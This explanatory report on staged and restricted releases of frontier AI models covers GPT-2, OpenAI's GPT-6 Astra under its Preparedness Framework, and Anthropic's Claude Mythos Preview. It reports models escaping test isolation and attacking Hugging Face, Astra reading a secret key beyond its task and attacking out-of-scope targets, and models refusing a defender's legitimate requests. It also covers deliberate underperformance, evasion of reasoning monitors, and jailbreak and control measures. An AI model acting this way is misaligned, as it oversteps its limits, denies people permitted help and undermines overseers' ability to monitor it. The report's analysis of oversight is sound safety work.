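# Staged and restricted release of advanced AI models: how developers decide and how outsiders can check capability claims

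## What withholding, staging and restricting a release mean

Companies that train large AI models decide when each new model becomes available and who may use it. Most models go straight to general availability, where any customer can use them within the developer's terms. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, each time to more users or with more abilities. In a restricted release, only users approved by the developer or a government get the model or its strongest abilities. In 2026, the main reason developers gave for such limits was that their newest models could find software flaws and write working attacks that exploit them.

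A decision to withhold, stage or restrict a release rests on a claim about what the model can do, but it also makes that claim hard to test, because people who doubt that the model is too dangerous to sell cannot run it. The developer also gains if people believe the claim, since it makes the model seem impressive.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. That day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified. He also checked one of the company's examples. An Anthropic researcher had described a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a server running the OpenBSD operating system. Willison found the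 fix, dated 25 March 2026, in OpenBSD's public list of fixes, and the surrounding code was 27 years old. His check is some evidence for Anthropic's claims, but it confirms only one bug, and Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws.

### From internal use to published weights

Release is a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems that anyone can download in full. The table below adapts that range to the choices developers faced in 2026. In the table, hosted access means that the model stays on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the developer.

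| Release choice | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Yes | GPT-4, for about six months before its launch |
| Vetted partners | Approved organisations | Yes, by closing accounts | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Limited public version | Anyone, with some risky abilities blocked | Yes, by closing accounts or tightening the blocks | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
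| General availability | Any customer, within the terms | Yes, by withdrawing the model | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | No | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |

The rows can overlap, because a developer can sell one version of a model to the public while restricting another. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

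A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access later, but this only affects future use. Closing a customer's account does not delete an attack program the customer has already saved. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. Sites that host downloads can remove a model, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that determined users can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded again, and can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Giving weights only to approved researchers is a weak compromise, because researchers share within their own circles. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, somebody leaked them 12 days in.

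A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Staff may work with variants that lack the usual safety filters, and an internal model often has access to the company's code and training systems. Outsiders see little of this; laws in California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but leave them wide discretion over the content. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that for most concerns it does not matter whether a model in internal use is also on sale.

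The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through the barriers isolating it from other networks. The same article summarised an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that internal use alone would not guarantee safety. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

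### GPT-2, the precedent from 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and withheld the larger ones, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019) the company listed the abuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

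OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts still use those figures.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so each release exposed the public to somewhat more risk than the last, and OpenAI could use what it learnt from a smaller model when deciding about the next. Meanwhile, Cornell tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

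Between steps, OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers: people with little skill, people able to program a malicious product, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They found some discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They conceded that they could not observe the well-funded groups well.

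By November the evidence was mixed. Readers in the Cornell study rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, and OpenAI treated the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and wanted to give other developers a complete test case.

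That lack of evidence deserves less weight than OpenAI gave it, because only the smaller versions were publicly available and the monitoring covered places where skilled attackers have little reason to talk. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that staging mainly affects the low and middle tiers of attackers.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that 80 graphics processors running for a month could train an equivalent model for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. At that cost, withholding the model was less of an obstacle to a government planning to interfere in an election, which could easily pay, than to a small research group, which could not. Howard still saw value in a couple of months' warning before others caught up, and did not claim to know whether OpenAI should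 have released the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who helped publish a recreated version, told MIT Technology Review in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

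Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the model to get attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported both that complaint and a much warmer reception among people who work on AI policy. IEEE Spectrum quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, calling the underlying research "perfectly ordinary". The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but refused academics, so nobody with the expertise to judge the danger could do so. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them.

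Nobody outside OpenAI could establish its motives, but after nine months anyone could download the full version of the model and test its ability.

### What had changed by 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as files that it could not take back. Most leading models of 2026 are instead hosted. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) lists eight flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba launched that month, none of which users can download. The developer of a hosted model can therefore begin a new stage by admitting more customers or removing some blocks on use, and can reverse the change if it sees abuse. When a staged release ends in published weights, everyone can eventually test the developer's original claim. Outsiders have no such assurance with a hosted model, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan to make it generally available.

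The feared harm is also easier to measure, because testers can check whether an attack program works, while a survey of how credible readers find a text is only a loose guide to what a propagandist could do with it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security work, in November 2026, it reported a success rate of 48.5% on ExploitGym, its test of attacking specified flaws, up from 32.1% for the previous version. International Business Times cautioned in *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* that independent verification of the company's results was still limited.

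Vetted users now do practical work with the model, whereas GPT-2's partners only studied it. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first to use GPT-6 Cyber. Governments have also influenced who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the request of the Trump administration, ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

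One argument against OpenAI's 2019 decision has lost much of its force. The company had called the decision "responsible disclosure", the security practice in which a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF replied that waiting would achieve nothing definite, because no maker could issue a fix for believable fake news. That objection doesn't apply to software flaws, because a head start gives maintainers time to fix them.

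### The vocabulary of cyber tests

Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into working code that abuses it. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same task.

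A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. After someone detects an attack on such a flaw, a fix takes a median of 9 days to arrive, according to research that the economist Thomas Mosk cites in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Publicly known flaws also remain dangerous because many users install fixes late. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows.

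Testers often measure these skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a string of text behind a flaw in a program and the model passes if it returns the string. The results are easy to mark, but each puzzle stands alone and the tester knows a solution exists. By Mosk's account, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and no model could solve any a year earlier.

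A simulated network is closer to a real break-in because the attacker has to get past a series of barriers to reach the target. The institute's version takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so the result cannot show how the same attack would fare against a company that notices and responds.

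Scores also depend on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and computing power a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability. Two honest testers can therefore get different scores for the same model, and a low score may mean only that the tester used too little computing power.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Two novelists, for example, would both get full marks on a primary-school spelling test, so it couldn't show which of them spells better. Contamination inflates a model's score because the model saw the questions or answers in training. Tests that use old software flaws are especially prone to this, because published write-ups often explain exactly how each flaw works.

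Even a perfect test score doesn't show how much harm releasing a model would do. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. A model adds little risk if several similar ones are already available, but the first of its kind might add more. Assessing marginal risk must therefore start with what attackers already do. The think tank CSIS found in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that most attackers who used AI were running familiar operations faster and more cheaply, and that groups with middling skill and resources stood to gain the most.

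The measure can make a release look harmless when the total danger is large. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and that other downloadable models did about as well. Publication therefore added little on that test, but the best models, including downloadable ones, were within five points of human experts' estimated score.

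*International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions also accumulate. In GPT-2's staged release, for example, the last step raised credibility by only 0.19 points, but the last two together raised it by 0.84. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve every step without ever examining the total increase.

Anyone considering a restricted release has to decide when the harm it prevents justifies keeping the model from people who would use it well. That decision depends on what counts as a new model rather than an enlarged or modified version of an old one. The developer claims both that the restriction is justified and that the model is new, but few others can run the model, so how can outsiders check these claims?

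## Written capability thresholds and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Some developers try to decide, before they build a model, what would make them hold it back. They write down capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or delay release, and test each new model against them. A rule written in advance should be harder to relax than a decision made in launch week, when the product is finished and competitors are close. OpenAI applied its rule to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It announced on 1 September that the model had reached its top threshold for cyber ability, and released it on 3 September.

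### How the rule works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it can trace a plausible path from the ability to a harm of that size and can measure models' progress. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI decided that three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

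OpenAI defines two thresholds for each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

Staff then run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They can follow up with slower work, such as trials led by experts. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best tools available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

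If the model has reached a capability threshold, the group must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list how the harm could happen, match each possibility with safeguards, and set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. They consider both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm without being asked. The group can then recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release, or ask for more testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

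Crossing a threshold therefore does not rule out a release. It obliges OpenAI to satisfy itself that the safeguards are good enough.

### OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels

Both cyber levels refer to hardened targets, which are systems whose owners have added defences so that a single flaw is rarely enough to take control of them.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do (either ability is enough) | Automate complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal alone |
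| Harm OpenAI fears | Many more cyberattacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by a single actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |
| When safeguards must be in place | Before release, and before large-scale internal use | During development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

A model that lets a criminal gang run far more of its usual break-ins could meet the High threshold without meeting the Critical one. To be Critical, a model has to beat strong defences and do nearly all the work itself.

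The 2025 text is much stricter about Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model at the time and expected to update the framework again before building one.

OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyber ability in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came later, was also High.

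### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic set theirs

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Because this threshold depends on the harm the model adds, not on how independently it works, a model that made human hackers far more dangerous could cross it while still needing a human at every step, and so fall short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. If a model reaches the full threshold, staff must write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve it before general release.

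Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require specific safeguards at set levels of ability, much as OpenAI's policy does. The versions in force during 2025 had binding thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but for cyber operations they committed Anthropic only to investigate further. Anthropic had also promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the new text, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections.

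Anthropic now relies more on periodic risk reports, in which it describes the dangers of its models and argues that its safeguards are adequate. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company concluded it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in that report.

A long report can address dangers that nobody foresaw when the thresholds were written. But it is harder to hold a company to such a report, because a reader who disagrees has to dispute an argument. A reader of OpenAI's framework can at least ask whether the model crossed a threshold and whether the company then did what it had promised.

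### The early warning and the delays

OpenAI had already paused some training before it had doubts about Astra. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a cyber test, run with the usual safeguards switched off, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the models it meant to release.

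Soon afterwards, on 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

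Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of jobs involving Astra. It also described the new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

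OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to the threshold. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had slipped by some weeks because everything stopped after the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI might have tightened its security in August even without a written rule. But the threshold led directly to one change on 7 August, when OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all tool use by Astra because the model might be Critical. The company had already required monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models used tools.

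### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Exposure to these flaws in training might have inflated the score, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers.

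OpenAI ran another internal test on the kinds of software that confine programs, read files and filter network traffic. It contains 22 challenges, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one.

The expert-led trials are the most relevant to the definition of Critical because they used real products and limited human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it split the work among as many as 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

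One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. The other target was a hardened operating system, where Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the product names.

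These trials are strong evidence that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software almost unaided. They are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with it, because OpenAI tests for the threshold under generous conditions and sells the model with its safeguards on.

### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI needed to show that malicious users could not get at this ability, and that Astra would not misuse it unprompted.

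On the first point, its most quoted figure comes from a fixed set of cyber jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so the gap is much too large to be chance. But it probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had other AI models write the jailbreaks, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. Half of the jailbreaks also came from attackers that OpenAI had used to produce training data, so Astra may have learnt to resist that style of attack. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not trained Astra against.

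Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests, and a real attacker can keep trying. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%.

This test measured only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of defence. In the released product, safety classifiers check what users ask and what Astra writes, and in higher-risk uses the system can hold back an answer while a second check takes place. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep asking for dangerous help. When OpenAI attacked the whole system with automated tools, known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, but the company also found new jailbreaks that obtained some help with exploit development. It added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it released the model.

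On the second point, OpenAI recreated part of the situation behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that was outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledged that the test covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, however, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment.

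OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work to see how Astra would have behaved. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

The main weakness OpenAI admitted is in this kind of monitoring, which relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating and has more control over what its reasoning contains. When users gave instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.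 When instructed to, Astra could also deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without triggering the alarm that summons OpenAI's security team.

This weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better behaved. The monitor judged the replayed coding tasks by reading the chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less. Three findings reduce this concern. Most of the evasion happened because OpenAI told the model to do it. A monitor built for the sabotage test, which could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning, caught nearly every attempt. And Astra could not hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, which limits how complicated a hidden plan could be. But the monitoring in the public product runs alongside the model and does not approve each step, so harm can occur before it reacts.

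OpenAI addressed part of the remaining risk by limiting the release. Anyone could use Astra for ordinary work, but the company restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

### How much the rule left to OpenAI's judgement

The framework does not define "many" or "hardened", and the case for Critical depends on both words. OpenAI had other results, but the only widely used products for which it published a full account of a complete attack were one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The browser trial also involved some human intervention, because the experts noticed the missing protections and told Astra to try again on the proper version. The definition refers to "hardened real-world critical systems" and allows no human intervention,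 but OpenAI's public summary refers to "well-protected systems" and to no person "guiding each step". A strict reader could have placed Astra just below Critical.

OpenAI resolved the doubt cautiously in this case, but the same wording would have allowed the opposite decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It pointed out that AI might make human hackers vastly more effective before it automated anything, and that a threshold worded around automation could miss this.

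The test for safeguards is even looser. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, but did not say what figure would have been too low. The same critique had argued that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. On monitoring, OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not give the limit.

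OpenAI also applied the instruction to halt development flexibly. In August it stopped some work on Astra and continued the work that met its new security requirements. It can argue that the instruction did not yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that it had specified the protections it wanted by the time it confirmed the finding. However, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this point, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September system card repeats the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model requires while it had one waiting for release, which writing the rule in advance was supposed to prevent.

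OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, built some of the most important tests, supervised the expert trials and judged the safeguards. Outside testers contributed evidence but had no vote. The full report on the safeguards is confidential, partly because it could help attackers, so the public has only a summary.

OpenAI has reasons both to rate a model Critical and to avoid doing so. The rating brings delay and expense, but it also signals to customers that the model is extraordinarily able. By contrast, the company's commercial interest clearly favours judging a model's safeguards good enough. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security work as a crucial source of revenue.

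Laws have begun to put some outside pressure on these promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of both, so OpenAI still chooses its own thresholds.

### The case for flexibility

A precise rule would have to name particular tests and scores, which go out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired two automated tests that it used to identify High models because they are saturated. If it had defined Critical in 2025 as a perfect score on a test like ExploitBench, a model could have met that definition partly by remembering published flaws. A dangerous model can also fall short of a fixed score when elicitation is weak. Expert judgement can correct for both problems.

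Loose wording also made it easier to act early. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security with a few days of results and no proof, more than three weeks before it was confident that Astra was Critical. A rule that applied only after a definite finding would have left the model less protected during those weeks.

A total ban on releasing Critical models would also hinder defenders, since the skills that make Astra dangerous also help people find and fix flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that even the limits OpenAI chose will block some legitimate defensive work. Hugging Face had already faced this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it during an attack because its requests looked like hacking. The company had to use a Chinese model with published weights instead.

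The 2025 critique gives another reason for leniency. When a developer hosts its own model, small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for High models, which mostly increase the number of familiar attacks, but less reassuring for Critical ones, because OpenAI defined that level around an attacker who could cause a catastrophe alone, perhaps at the first attempt.

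Competition, Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, is the most contested argument. OpenAI's framework makes a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The argument from competition depends on whether rivals really would press ahead, and each company has an interest in assuming that they would. OpenAI justified Astra's release by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, not by using this exception.

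These are good reasons to let experts judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but weaker reasons not to disclose which results would stop a release. OpenAI's staff already set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. If the company published even some of those levels before testing began, outsiders could tell whether 91.5% was a pass.

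## Withholding to give defenders a head start: Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under a rule it had written more than a year earlier. Anthropic had no such rule when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It judged the model too good at attacking software to sell to everyone, and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

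### What Anthropic claimed and who got access

Anthropic's researchers had spent several weeks using the model to look for unknown flaws in real software, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test those guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial bugs.

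The researchers reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, including one that combined four flaws to escape a browser's protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning.

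Anthropic was more worried about the model developing exploits than about it finding vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls exploit development one of the main reasons for the restriction, because the model could turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it generally. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity.

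Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. In August, Anthropic began offering business customers code scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Customers received the results but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

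### A decision that no rule required

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale. Under that policy, the company had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and the automation of AI research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

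Because Anthropic acted on judgement, it could respond to a rapid improvement in its models' ability to exploit security flaws. A month before the launch, it had written that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

However, a company that restricts a model by judgement can lift the restriction the same way, and outsiders have nothing to check the decision against. Anthropic wrote in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models in this class. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with some risky abilities blocked.

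The safeguards may have been good enough by June. Anthropic had planned from the start to try new safeguards on a less capable model, and in May it said it expected a general release in the near future. But it had not published how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not check whether the June safeguards met the standard that no company had met in May. Anthropic did follow the wording of its April statement, which said only that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available.

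The April decision also doesn't commit Anthropic to treating its next model the same way. If that model is equally dangerous and a competitor is about to release something similar, Anthropic can decide differently without breaking a promise.

### The head-start argument

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare them with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to make it crash. People once worried that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. In the short run, attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. A restricted release is meant to get defenders through that period, and it works only if four things are true:

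1. Attackers do not yet have equally good tools.
2. Defenders with the model can find dangerous flaws in the time available.
3. Maintainers write fixes, and users install them, before attackers exploit the same flaws.
4. No developer puts an equally capable model within attackers' reach before that work is done.

### What attackers could already do

The evidence for the first premise is good for exploit development. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard setup, though one did so twice with a proprietary setup. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts. On ExploitGym, which then had 898 tasks, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15.

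Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The research organisation combined about fifteen cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

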